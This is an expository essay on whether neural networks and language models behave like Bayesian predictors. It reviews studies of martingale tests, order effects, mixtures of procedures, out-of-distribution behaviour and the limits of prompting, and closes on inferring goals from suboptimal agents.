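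On more realistic data, it is harder to tell which limit matters. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) studies a language model trained on text with a hidden variable that has eight possible values. In the best layer, a linear readout of the optimal belief state had an R² of 0.49. The readout picked the correct value 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an optimal observer. The model's belief state looked like a noisier version of the optimal one. The noise could come from limited capacity or incomplete training, and the result fits the first view equally well.

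### When almost anything is a constrained optimum

Psychologists have had a similar argument about Bayesian explanations of human behaviour. In *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that these explanations are too flexible. If people depart from the predicted optimum, a theorist can change the assumed prior, the penalties for different errors or the limits on processing until the behaviour looks optimal again. They also complained that researchers rarely compare Bayesian models with simpler alternatives that might fit just as well.

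Thomas Griffiths, Nick Chater, Dennis Norris and Alexandre Pouget replied in the same year. They distinguished the Bayesian framework, which no single experiment can refute, from particular models, which experiments can test. They added that researchers can use such models without claiming that people are optimal. In their view, we should judge the framework by whether it keeps producing successful models.

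The reply is reasonable, but it means that evidence for one model does not automatically support the general claim that learners are the best their limits allow. That claim is empty if we can choose any limits we like. A learner that gives heads a probability of 0.9 whatever it sees is the best predictor among those that can only output 0.9. We could describe any other learner as a constrained optimum by choosing a penalty that is zero for its own behaviour and large for everything else.

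It therefore matters whether researchers set the limits before seeing the behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues limited their networks' memory in advance, and the limit explained most of the shortfall on some tasks but only part of it on others. Piotrowski and colleagues also knew the architecture in advance. They chose their formula partly because they had noticed how attention weights decline with distance, but most of the predictions they then derived from it about other parts of the network were correct. Carroll and colleagues took their formula from an existing theory and measured complexity separately, though they tested only qualitative predictions.

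Wurgaft and colleagues are somewhere in between, because they took the general form of their two terms from earlier findings about neural networks and estimated complexity from programs, but fitted the weight on complexity to behaviour. A stricter test would fit α, β and γ on one set of networks and use the same values to predict when networks of a different width memorise their tasks.

A network may not be the best predictor its limits allow, even when those limits are correctly identified. Genewein and colleagues trained each architecture ten times with the same task distribution and amount of training, so a run that ended up much worse than the best one was not a constrained optimum in any useful sense. Dalal and colleagues' network was not one either during its long plateau on rotations, because its architecture allowed the better solution throughout.

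A defender of the third view could count training time, the optimiser and the random starting weights as limits. Training time is sensible to include because we can choose it in advance and calculate its effect, as Wurgaft and colleagues tried to do. But once the limits include the exact starting weights, the order of the data and every step of the optimiser, only one outcome is possible. That outcome is trivially the best, and we can predict it only by running the training.

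## Fourth view: the learner has no single coherent model

On the fourth view, a network's forecasts may not come from a single rule. The other three views assume that they do, whether that rule is the optimal one with errors, the optimal one for a different prior, or the optimal one under tight limits. Training lowers the average loss, and a network can reach a low loss with several procedures that each work in some contexts. The loss does not require these procedures to be consistent with each other.

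Suppose a learner applies Laplace's formula to all the flips of a coin for the first 20 flips, and after that only to the last five. If the first 15 flips are heads and the next five are tails, its forecast for heads is 16/22, or 0.73. The next flip is a head, and the forecast drops to 2/7, or 0.29, because only one of the last five flips was a head. A Bayesian learner, with any prior over coins, would never lower its forecast for heads after seeing a head. We can describe this learner completely by giving its two rules and the point where it switches between them, and calling it Bayesian would only obscure that switch.

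On the fourth view, no compact set of beliefs about likely sources accounts for the learner's forecasts. This is compatible with the learner being optimal for some source, since every predictor trivially is. If the view is right, the beliefs we infer from one part of a network's behaviour will mislead us about other parts.

### Forecasts that should not drift

For coins, we can test whether a learner's beliefs are coherent without guessing its prior. If they are coherent, the current forecast must equal the expected value of the next one. This is the martingale property, on which predictive Monte Carlo also relies.

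An exchangeable predictor's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts it would make after seeing the next flip. Let A and B be the next two flips. Swapping them changes no probability, so B is as likely as A to land heads, given the flips so far. The probability for A is the current forecast, and the probability for B is the average of the forecasts the predictor would make after seeing A. Every mixture of coins is exchangeable, so a single violation rules out all priors over coins.

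Now suppose the forecast of heads is 2/3, but would be 0.75 after a head and 0.60 after a tail. The average of these two, weighted by the current forecast, is 0.70. This predictor could raise its forecast, on average, by generating an imaginary flip, which contains no information about the coin.

Passing the test proves less. Suppose a learner starts at 1/2 and after each flip moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. By its own probabilities, its next forecast will on average equal its current one, so it passes. But it forecasts 0.48 after a head then a tail, and 0.52 after a tail then a head. The order would not matter if it had a prior over coins, so it has no such prior either.

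### Testing language models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the first systematic test of the martingale property in language models. They give the example of a company halfway through a drug trial that asks a language model to fill in the results for the remaining patients. If the model violates the martingale property, its prediction for a patient can depend on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last.

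They used three kinds of data: flips of coins with bias 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, normally distributed numbers with a variance of 1, and invented patient records in which a fever raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%. The prompts described the data as independent draws from one source. The models were Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some tests, GPT-4, all of them now old. Each model read a list of observations and continued it many times. Falck and colleagues then compared three statistics with those of an exact Bayesian predictor:

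- **Drift:** the average of the first half of a continuation minus the average of the second half, which should be zero apart from chance.
- **Correlation:** whether a generated value is related as strongly to distant later values as to the one right after it.
- **Spread:** how much estimates of the hidden parameter vary between continuations. This should shrink with the square root of the number of observations.

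After 50 coin flips, most models' continuations of 25 flips stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Continuations of 100 flips left the range more often. When Llama 2 and Mistral read 100 flips and generated 1,000 more, they drifted steadily towards one side of the coin. On numbers with a mean of −1, every model except GPT-3.5 deviated clearly even in short continuations. GPT-3.5's numbers had a variance of only 0.71, but a Bayesian who knows that the noise has a variance of 1 should produce numbers with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on the patient records. The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came close to the Bayesian rate.

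Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This seems right for exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, but it doesn't imply the fourth view. A nearly Bayesian network with occasional lapses would fit the first view, and it could still fail their checks. If it had a 1% chance of a lapse at each flip, 22% of 25-flip continuations and 63% of 100-flip continuations would contain at least one. Falck and colleagues raise this possibility, which is why they concentrated on short continuations and discarded outliers. When they fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on similar data, it came closer to passing, though it still failed some checks.

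A predictor that fails the test may still have a Bayesian model of a source that isn't exchangeable. Suppose a predictor gives equal prior weight to the machine with coins of every bias and to the Markov chain that repeats its last outcome with probability 2/3. After one head, both hypotheses give 2/3 for another head. For the flip after that, the coins still give 2/3 but the chain gives 5/9, so the expected value of the next forecast is 0.61, not 2/3. The predictor therefore fails the test even though it follows Bayes' rule exactly. Language models train on text, where order usually matters, so it wouldn't be surprising if they kept some weight on such sources whatever the prompt said.

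Falck and colleagues discuss one theory of this kind, in which a language model infers the hidden concept behind a prompt as if a hidden Markov model had produced the text. They argue that under the theory's own assumptions the model should treat a list of examples almost as exchangeable. This theory therefore can't excuse large violations of exchangeability, though other theories with ordered sources might.

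### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable and ask how much log loss this costs them. Suppose the Bayesian forecast is 2/3, and a model forecasts 0.60 when it reads the examples in one order and 0.73 in the other. Its excess loss is about 0.01 nats on average. If we average the two forecasts first, almost all of the excess disappears. In general, they prove that

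average excess loss of a single ordering = excess loss of the averaged forecast + cost of using a single ordering,

where the last term is never negative.

Chlon and colleagues tested two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 on random binary symbols, after mixing a 1% share of the uniform distribution into every forecast. After 256 symbols, the excess loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger one. Forecasts averaged over orderings diverged from the Bayesian ones by only about 0.002 and 0.001 bits (with the divergence taken in the opposite direction, which matters little for such small values). They also found where the smaller model stored the counts of earlier symbols. Copying this part of its internal state from one prompt into another moved the second prompt's forecast more than 85% of the way to the first's. The model therefore seems to rely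 on roughly the same summary as Laplace's formula.

They trace the order effects to position encoding, the signal that gives a transformer each symbol's position. When they changed the position numbers so that every example appeared to start at the same place, the variance between orderings fell by a factor of about 21, although the loss rose slightly. The same change badly damaged performance on a task where the first example did matter. They also trained small transformers on coin flips with four kinds of position encoding and with none. Order effects necessarily vanished without an encoding, because the rest of that network is designed not to depend on order. After averaging over orderings, all five versions had an excess loss of about 0.002 bits per symbol.

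Position encoding therefore plausibly causes much of the order sensitivity. However, Chlon and colleagues did not repeat the drift tests, and averaging over orderings would not guarantee that a model passes them. Suppose a learner gives heads a probability of 2/3 after one head, 0.9 after two heads, and 0.5 after one head and one tail in either order. Its forecasts depend only on the counts, yet after one head the expected value of its next forecast is 0.77 rather than 2/3. Falck and colleagues also shuffled the observations afresh for each continuation in their drift tests, and the drift remained. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) takes a more practical approach. It acknowledges that language models are only approximately Bayesian in long continuations, encourages order-independent generation, and filters out continuations that look non-Bayesian.

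A small excess loss can't settle the dispute in any case, because a good collection of procedures would have a small excess loss too.

### Several procedures in one network

More direct evidence comes from small networks whose procedures researchers can identify. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024), Park, Lubana and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a fixed set of 4 to 2,048 Markov chains, each with ten states. They found the four procedures that Gibson and colleagues later studied. A network can either identify the training chain or estimate a chain's statistics afresh, and it can do either using how often each state occurs or using the transitions between states.

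Two tests showed which procedure a network used. Shuffling a sequence removes information about which state follows which, so it worsens forecasts only in networks that use transitions. To test for reliance on remembered chains, Park and colleagues gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its forecasts were closer to the training chains than to another random set. The dominant procedure changed with the number of chains, the amount of training and the length of the input. A network four times wider needed 16 times as many chains before it estimated transitions from the input sequence.

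Often no single procedure adequately described a network, so they modelled its forecasts as a weighted average of all four, much as Wurgaft and colleagues later did with two. For each stage of training, they fitted one set of weights to sequences from the training chains. The weighted average matched the network's forecasts almost perfectly, and the same weights predicted how well the network did on chains it had never seen. With 64 training chains, generalisation was transient. After about 1,000 steps, the weight shifted slowly from the procedure that estimates transitions afresh to the one that identifies remembered chains, and the network's performance on new chains got worse.

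In a footnote, Park and colleagues point out that identifying a chain and estimating it afresh are both Bayesian, with different priors. An average of Bayesian predictors can also be Bayesian, under a wider prior that covers them all, but its weights must then shift within each sequence towards whichever predictor has done better so far. For example, an equal mixture could combine Laplace's formula with the rule that repeats the last flip with probability 2/3. After ten heads in a row, Laplace's formula gives another head a probability of 0.92, and the repeating rule gives it 0.67. With fixed weights, the mixture forecasts 0.79. A Bayesian would by then have 87% of the weight on Laplace's formula, which gave ten heads a much higher probability than the repeating rule did, and would forecast 0.89.

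On a sequence that fitted none of the remembered chains, a Bayesian average would soon give those chains little weight, so its forecasts for new chains would stay good. The forecasts of Park and colleagues' networks for new chains got worse, as expected with fixed weights. The networks therefore don't seem to have averaged over strategies within a single input as a Bayesian would. This is consistent with Wurgaft and colleagues' account, because the weights in their formula depend on the training data, not the current input.

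One of the four procedures is also not Bayesian on its own for these chains. A Bayesian would use the chain's transitions both to identify the chain and to forecast, but this procedure uses them only to forecast. It identifies the chain by how often each state occurs, as if the symbols were independent.

### Gradient descent as a rival description

Even a single procedure can have a description that mentions no prior. The regression networks of Raventós and colleagues came close to ridge regression, which is Bayesian for normally distributed weights. Another possibility is that such a network carries out gradient descent on the examples in its input: it starts from weights of zero and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the squared error. For a single weight w, one example (x, y) and a step size η, each step is

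w ← w + ηx(y − wx).

In the earlier example with x = 1, y = 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.25, ridge regression estimates the weight as 0.40. Seven steps of gradient descent with η = 0.2 give 0.395. The gradient descent estimate falls short of 0.5 because the procedure stops early, and no prior is involved. With x = 2 and y = 1, ridge regression gives 0.47, but the same seven steps give 0.50. Inputs of different sizes could therefore distinguish the two descriptions.

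According to Falck and colleagues, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues proved that transformers can implement ridge regression and other classical methods, and Yu Bai and colleagues extended this to gradient descent and to transformers that choose a different algorithm for each task. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. A network that chose among algorithms would fit the fourth view well. But gradient descent alone is not evidence against a Bayesian description. With the penalty 0.25w² added to the squared error, gradient descent converges to the ridge estimate after enough steps, so it may be how a network computes a Bayesian forecast.

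### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

A network might also forecast well on its training task with knowledge that doesn't carry over to related ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed an inductive-bias probe to test for this. The probe requires a proposed world model that assigns a state to every input. In its simplest form, it has four steps:

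1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset from these labels.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the dataset.
3. Record the copy's predictions on new inputs.
4. Repeat with many random labellings, and compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

If the network relies on the proposed states, each copy should make the same prediction for two inputs with the same state, and often different predictions for inputs with different states. In one test, the inputs described a walker on a line with five positions. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take the walker from position 1 to position 2, so each copy should make the same prediction for both.

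A transformer whose top prediction was always a legal move scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, training on games left the transformer's first score at about 0.70 and lowered the second from 0.84 to 0.62. Networks tended to group boards that had the same legal next moves. They seem to have a coarser model, which keeps what they need to predict the next move, rather than no model at all.

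In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The states in this test were the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of Newtonian mechanics, and the labels were simple functions of them. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

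They then fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. When they ran a program that searches for formulas on the predictions for five samples of solar systems, it returned five different formulas, three of which did not contain the distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that had access to the true states. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on piecemeal heuristics. They also cite two studies of network internals, one on Othello and one on arithmetic, that found "bags of heuristics" instead of a coherent model.

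The five formulas are weaker evidence than they seem, because such a search returns some formula even when it is fitting noise. The poor transfer is more convincing, but it shows only that the network did not extrapolate like Newton. The network could still have a different coherent model, as Johannes Kepler did when he predicted orbits accurately with ellipses and no law of force. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test a world model that somebody has specified.

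Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that Vafa and colleagues' encoding of the data was partly to blame. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave the network no information about which bins were neighbours. In the trained network, positions read from the vectors for these bins matched the true ones only roughly (R² = 0.86), which would make distances, and therefore forces, hard to calculate.

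Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. When a network received the last 100 positions as input, they could read the shape of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² = 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). When a network received only the last two positions, the results reversed, and the R² for the force was 0.999. Two positions are enough to apply Newton's laws but reveal little about the whole ellipse. The network with the longer input predicted orbits more accurately, so lower loss went with Kepler's description rather than Newton's.

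Liu and colleagues' result is a good example of how a network can fail a test for one model because it has learned another, but it doesn't show that the original network had a coherent model of ellipses. They used a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, the stars varied in mass. They also measured what information the activations contained, but did not run the inductive-bias probe, which tests whether a network uses such information when it learns something new.

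### What would refute the fourth view

Like the other views, this one can't be tested if we can add a new procedure to explain every surprising result. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by using only four procedures and predicting performance on new chains from weights fitted to old ones. The view also allows a network to be Bayesian in some contexts, so a close match to Bayesian predictions on coin flips alone can't refute it.

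To refute this view for a particular network, we would fix a class of sources in advance, estimate a prior from some of the network's forecasts and use that prior to predict the rest. The held-out forecasts should cover longer sequences, unfamiliar tasks and the network's own long continuations, where a change of procedure is most likely to show. If one prior predicted them all, we would not need separate procedures to explain them. Finding several distinct mechanisms inside the network would not change that conclusion, because a single coherent calculation can have many parts.

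The regression network that Aswadi and colleagues trained on eight tasks would be a good place to try this. Its apparent beliefs on unfamiliar tasks matched neither the memorising nor the generalising predictor. If a third prior, estimated from half of the unfamiliar prompts, predicted the full forecasts on the other half, the fourth view would be wrong about that network. If every prompt seemed to need its own prior, the view would gain support.

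## Which view predicts behaviour outside the training distribution

All four views can fit a network's forecasts on the sequences it trained on. But they predict different behaviour on longer sequences, new tasks and inputs absent from training, so what the network does in those cases is the best evidence for choosing between them.

How far a network's forecasts can be from the training optimum depends on how much the test data differ from the training data. If no task is more than ten times as common in testing as in training, then no history is either, so the average KL divergence between the network's forecasts and the ones that were optimal in training can grow at most tenfold. A network with an excess loss of 0.01 nats per sequence in training would have an average divergence of at most 0.1 nats per sequence in testing, whichever view is right.

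*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related guarantee for transformers that estimate quantities such as the average effect of a medical treatment. The guarantee covers nearly all of the populations in a moderately changed test distribution, but not a particular population fixed in advance, because a network can fail badly on one population with almost no effect on its average loss. To cover a fixed population, the number of training datasets must grow exponentially with the complexity of the training prior, instead of roughly quadratically.

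### A fair coin after training on two biased ones

Ferenc Huszár's note *A Research Question* proposes a test further outside the training distribution. The test involves training a network on flips of coins that land heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, then examining what it forecasts after seeing flips of a fair coin.

An exact Bayesian with only those two hypotheses would typically become nearly certain of one of them, like the earlier learner that considered only biases of 0.3 and 0.7. Each head doubles the odds of the 2/3 coin and each tail halves them. Once the Bayesian is nearly certain of either coin, its forecasts have an excess log loss of about 0.059 nats per flip.

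Huszár points out that training doesn't determine what a network will do here. About one training sequence in 4,500 has exactly 50 heads in its first 100 flips, but only about one in 10²⁷ has exactly 500 heads in 1,000. The network could match the exact Bayesian, do better or produce nonsense, and its training loss would hardly differ.

On the first view, the network should lock on like the exact Bayesian, with errors about as small as in training.

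We can't use the second view to predict the network's behaviour until we know its implicit prior. If that prior covers coins of every bias, the network's forecasts should approach 1/2. This would count as a prediction only if we first estimated the prior from other forecasts.

On the third view, we can calculate the answer if we know the network's limits. Suppose it can track the lead of heads over tails only up to three in either direction. Its best long-run forecasts for the training coins then range from 0.34 to 0.66, depending on the lead. A fair coin produces all seven leads equally often in the long run, and the network loses 0.035 nats per flip. It does better than the exact Bayesian because it can't store enough evidence to become as certain.

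The fourth view makes no numerical prediction, but it leads us to expect that behaviour will change suddenly under unfamiliar conditions, and that networks with nearly the same training loss will behave differently from each other.

If a network beat the exact Bayesian on the fair coin, we would know that it was not doing exact inference over the two training coins, but not whether it used a wider prior, a short memory or some other procedure.

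### Sources that the optimal predictor gets wrong

Feder and Urbanke trained a transformer on coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, but tested it only on those biases. Their experiment with scrambled symbols is closer to Huszár's test, because the Bayesian predictor for the training family treats each symbol as a pair of independent states and so can't represent a scrambled source. A predictor that counted how often one symbol follows another would eventually learn such a source, but the transformer's loss stayed almost exactly equal to that of the misspecified Bayesian predictor.

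The match was less close early in the sequence. After 32 scrambled symbols, a transformer with two layers was losing 0.209 bits per symbol more than the exact Bayesian predictor, and two with four layers were each losing about 0.062 bits more. The larger networks came closer to the Bayesian predictor even on data for which that predictor was wrong.

Another test replaced the rules of one or both hidden processes after 256 symbols, although the transformer had trained only on sources whose rules stay the same. The exact Bayesian predictor for the training family assigns no probability to such a change, so it keeps averaging old evidence with new and adapts slowly. When both processes changed, it was still losing 0.417 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols, and the transformer was losing 0.416. Without a change, the figures were 0.062 and 0.066.

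Because the two processes are independent, changing both should also add twice as much loss as changing one. For the transformer, one change added 0.173 bits per symbol and two added 0.350. This evidence is weaker because any predictor that treats the processes separately and in the same way would show the doubling. The match in total loss is more specific evidence, and it favours the first view for these networks.

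### Coins with hidden switches

Genewein and colleagues (2023) trained their networks on coins that switched bias at unknown moments, so the networks had learned to allow for changes. Each new bias came from a prior that favours values near 0 and 1. For a coin with a fixed bias drawn from this prior, the optimal forecast of the probability of heads on the next flip, after h heads in n flips, is (h + ½)/(n + 1).

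The trained networks were simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with an added memory stack, and transformers. Each network's regret was its total log loss on a sequence of 256 coin flips minus that of a predictor that always knows the coin's current bias, averaged over 10,000 sequences.

They compared the networks with three exact algorithms. The KT Oracle is given the switch times and restarts its counts at each one, so it shows how well a predictor could do if it detected every switch immediately. Partition Tree Weighting is optimal for the recursive prior, which favours switches at the midpoints of the sequence and its halves. LIN averages over every possible way of dividing the sequence. Its prior gives a switch a probability of 1/(2k) after k flips of the same coin, so a switch becomes less likely the longer a coin has been in use.

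On sequences like those in training, the best runs came close to the exact algorithms, as the first view predicts. When the switches came at regular intervals, all the architectures quite reliably learned the timing and matched the KT Oracle.

Genewein and colleagues then changed the switching pattern without retraining the networks, so that each stretch was equally likely to last any number of flips from 1 to 256. Networks trained on LIN's prior performed much like the exact LIN algorithm. Networks trained on the recursive prior did slightly better than exact Partition Tree Weighting, and the ones that had matched it most closely in training seemed to have the smallest advantage. Apparently, because these networks had learned the training prior less exactly, they relied less on its assumptions about timing.

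The first view predicts the near-match but not the direction of the difference. On the second view, the networks might have a smoother prior over switching times. That is plausible, but total regret can't identify such a prior, and many other small errors could also lower regret when the reference predictor makes the wrong assumptions.

### Longer sequences

Genewein and colleagues also took networks trained on sequences of 256 flips and tested them on sequences of up to 4,096. Every architecture did worse relative to the exact algorithm as the sequences grew. The LSTMs, with or without a stack, held up best.

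Part of this decline comes from a change in the task. Under the recursive prior, the likeliest time for a switch is flip 128 in a sequence of 256 flips, but flip 256 in a sequence of 512. In one 512-flip sequence without any switches, an LSTM did worst relative to the exact algorithm around flips 128 and 384, as if the training pattern had started again after flip 256. The networks did worse than the exact algorithm when a switch happened at flip 256, and all except the transformer did better when none happened there. We would expect these errors from predictors that had learned the switching times of shorter sequences.

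The transformer, by contrast, struggled to predict the same 512-flip sequence from about flip 256 onwards, where the sequence became longer than any in training. Networks with other architectures trained on the same data and didn't break down there, so the task distribution alone can't explain this failure.

Cannella, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Universal priors*, derive an effect of input length from a transformer's architecture. Their networks take a list of counts, such as the number of accidents at each of 512 road junctions, and estimate the rate behind each count. The rates come from an unknown distribution, which the network has to infer from the whole list.

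These transformers have no signal for position, and attention averages over the list, so they respond to the proportions of different counts and not to the totals. Repeating the whole list four times leaves every estimate unchanged. If a network trained on 512 counts receives 2,048, it should therefore give each count a quarter of the usual weight:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^(512/2048)

This is the formula that Grünwald and van Ommen use to slow down learning when a model is wrong, but here the lower learning rate is a side effect of the architecture. The formula implies that longer lists help at first and then stop helping. In the experiments, the networks' errors tended to level off on long lists, and their estimates were close to those of a Bayesian who discounts the evidence in this way. The third view predicts the behaviour well here because a known limit determined the size of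 the effect in advance.

The same discount would change the result of Huszár's test. Suppose a network trained on sequences of 100 flips responds only to the proportion of heads. After 1,000 flips of a fair coin, one side typically leads by about 32 flips, and an exact Bayesian would give odds of about three billion to one for one of the false hypotheses. The network would treat this as a lead of 3.2 in 100 flips and give odds of about nine to one.

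### Broader training and new kinds of task

Cannella and colleagues also show that a Bayesian predictor can handle almost any change of task if its prior is broad enough. Each of their training lists used a random mixture of a few possible rates. They prove that the exact Bayesian predictor for this simple prior has nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret over all distributions of rates within a fixed range. As counts accumulate, its posterior concentrates near the actual distribution, even if that distribution would almost never have appeared in training. On two other families of distributions, their transformer did better than a strong standard method. The proof covers only the exact Bayesian predictor, so it applies to a transformer only if training brings the transformer close to that predictor.

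*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) describes similar results by Reuter and colleagues, who trained transformers on several kinds of statistical model. The transformers often stayed close to exact Bayesian methods when the test data came from a different distribution from the training data.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, found that transformers sometimes match the training-optimal predictor and sometimes depart from it. In one experiment, each task was a linear rule with ten weights. The first weight was 3 or −3 with equal probability, and the others came from a normal distribution. The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian predictor for this mixture, whatever the number of examples. The weights implied by the transformer's predictions on new inputs were also almost identical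 to the Bayesian predictor's.

Experiments with sums of waves of different frequencies tested where a network's biases come from. When all frequencies were equally common in the training functions, the network showed no bias towards any of them in fitting new examples. When low frequencies were more common, it was biased towards low frequencies. The bias therefore came from the training data and not from a general tendency of transformers towards smooth functions.

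The departures appeared when transformers trained on a diverse set of tasks were tested on function classes left out of training. The transformers could generalise to these classes, although the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks would not. Some networks generalised to a large set of tasks early in training and later lost the ability. Like the networks that approached ridge regression, they behaved for a time as if they had a wider prior than their training tasks justified. The second view describes this well, but the third is more useful for predicting when it will happen, because it takes into account how simple each solution is and how long the network has trained.

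### What a prompt can and cannot change

Prompting is another way to test whether a network has a particular prior. If a network updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, a prompt can produce only those posteriors that some sequence of observations could produce. Genewein and colleagues used this limit in the 2025 paper to predict which tasks a prompt could adapt a network to.

They started with transformers and LSTMs trained on coins of every bias. The aim was to make them optimal for a new machine holding equal numbers of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Without a prompt, the original predictor follows Laplace's formula. Its first forecast is 1/2, which is also right for the new machine. After one head, the optimal forecast for the two-coin machine is

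(0.2² + 0.8²) / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.68,

while Laplace's formula gives 0.667. Could a prompt make up the difference?

To keep the first forecast at 1/2, the prompt must contain equal numbers of heads and tails. With k of each, the forecast after one further head is (k + 2)/(2k + 3), which is 0.60 for k = 1 and approaches 1/2 as k grows. Every balanced prompt is evidence that the coin is fair, so it moves the forecast further from 0.68. Using no prompt isn't optimal either, because after ten heads in a row Laplace's formula gives 0.917, while the right forecast for the two-coin machine is 0.800.

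The posterior after h heads and t tails is proportional to θ^h(1−θ)^t, which never has more than one peak, so no prompt can produce the two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, that the two-coin machine needs. A single coin that lands heads 20% of the time needs only one peak, and a long enough prompt with 20% heads makes the posterior as narrow as we like around 0.2.

Genewein and colleagues tested this by searching all 64 possible prompts of six coin flips. They also tried soft prefixes, which are lists of numbers fed into the network in place of real symbols and adjusted to reduce its loss on the new task. A soft prefix can put the network into internal states that no sequence of heads and tails would produce.

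For a single coin of bias 0.2, no prompt of six flips was optimal, but the most flexible kind of soft prefix, also of length six, made both architectures nearly optimal. Both models' forecasts stayed good well beyond the 50 flips used for tuning. For the two-coin machine, soft prefixes reduced the loss but did not reach the optimum, even when they were 25 vectors long.

Tuning all the weights made both the transformer and the LSTM optimal for the two-coin machine. LoRA, which makes restricted changes to the weight matrices, also achieved this for the transformer, and tuning only certain input or output weights was enough for the LSTM. Unlike a prompt, these changes can replace the rule the network uses to update its forecasts.

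The failure of ordinary prompts strongly supports a Bayesian description of these networks, since the theory predicted it from the training distribution. The failure of soft prefixes is harder to interpret, because no sequence of observations corresponds to them, so the theory doesn't strictly apply. A soft prefix even brought an untrained transformer, which had no learned prior, close to the optimum for the two-coin machine, although its forecasts deteriorated rapidly after 50 flips.

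The limit also depends on the prior. If a network had trained only on coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both biases as likely as before. A Bayesian predictor that considers all computer programs could, with a suitable prompt, approximate any source that a computer can simulate, though the prompt might need to be extremely long. We therefore can't conclude from the coin experiments that prompting a large language model has the same limits.

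### Large models and natural text

Genewein and colleagues argue in the 2025 paper that models should approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. The argument is sound for contexts that are common in training, but for natural text nobody can compute the optimal predictor to check how close a model has come. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* makes the related point that, in language tasks, researchers can't distinguish Bayesian computation from learned heuristics or memorised templates without a known posterior.

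Developers have steadily lowered their models' loss on unseen text by training larger models on more data. We can't tell from this how far the models remain from the optimum, because we can measure only their total loss and not how much of it is unavoidable.

Suppose a model's loss falls from 0.60 to 0.50 nats per symbol. That removes two thirds of the avoidable loss if the unavoidable loss is 0.45, but only a fifth if it is 0.10.

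The total also doesn't show which errors remain, so a model with a lower loss might be as unreliable as before on unusual inputs.

We could learn more from controlled changes to the input, because they don't require knowing the optimal predictor for all text. Feder and Urbanke suggest two predictions for language models. If a text violates an assumption that held throughout training, the model should keep making the resulting errors however long the prompt is. If the source changes partway through, the model should adapt as slowly as a Bayesian who assumes that sources never change. They expect both predictions to fail when the training data are not fresh samples from a stable family of sources.

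The second prediction seems less likely to hold for ordinary text. Documents often change topic without warning, so a Bayesian predictor for such text would assign some probability to such changes and adapt quickly, as the networks trained on switching coins did.

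## What can be inferred from an agent that acts suboptimally

A predictor's forecasts are probabilities, so they show directly what it expects, whereas we see only an agent's actions, which depend on what it believes, what it wants and how it plans. Any of these may cause a poor action.

Suppose a slot machine has two arms and pays one coin for each win. The left arm wins 70% of the time and the right arm 40%. If an agent pulls the right arm, its choice fits three explanations. It may believe that the right arm wins 80% of the time. It may know the true odds but want to lose. Or it may know the odds and want coins, but plan with a sign error that makes it choose the arm with the lower expected payoff.

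We may learn little even from an optimal choice, because more than one policy can be optimal. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang et al., 2022) gives the example of two boxes of marbles whose colours determine the payoff. Both boxes pay zero on average, but one always pays zero and the other's payoff varies. An agent that maximises its expected payoff may take either box, while a risk-averse agent with the same beliefs takes the one that always pays zero.

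### Any goal can fit any behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this is possible without knowing how rational the agent is. They describe an agent as a pair of a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. All the agent's biases and mistakes are part of the planner. A pair fits the agent if p(R) is the agent's actual policy.

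They assume that the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy. Even then, every reward function fits, because some planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward is. If the policy is to pull the right arm every time, for example, all of these pairs fit:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner pulls the right arm regardless of the reward.
- The reward is 1 for pulling the right arm and 0 otherwise, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
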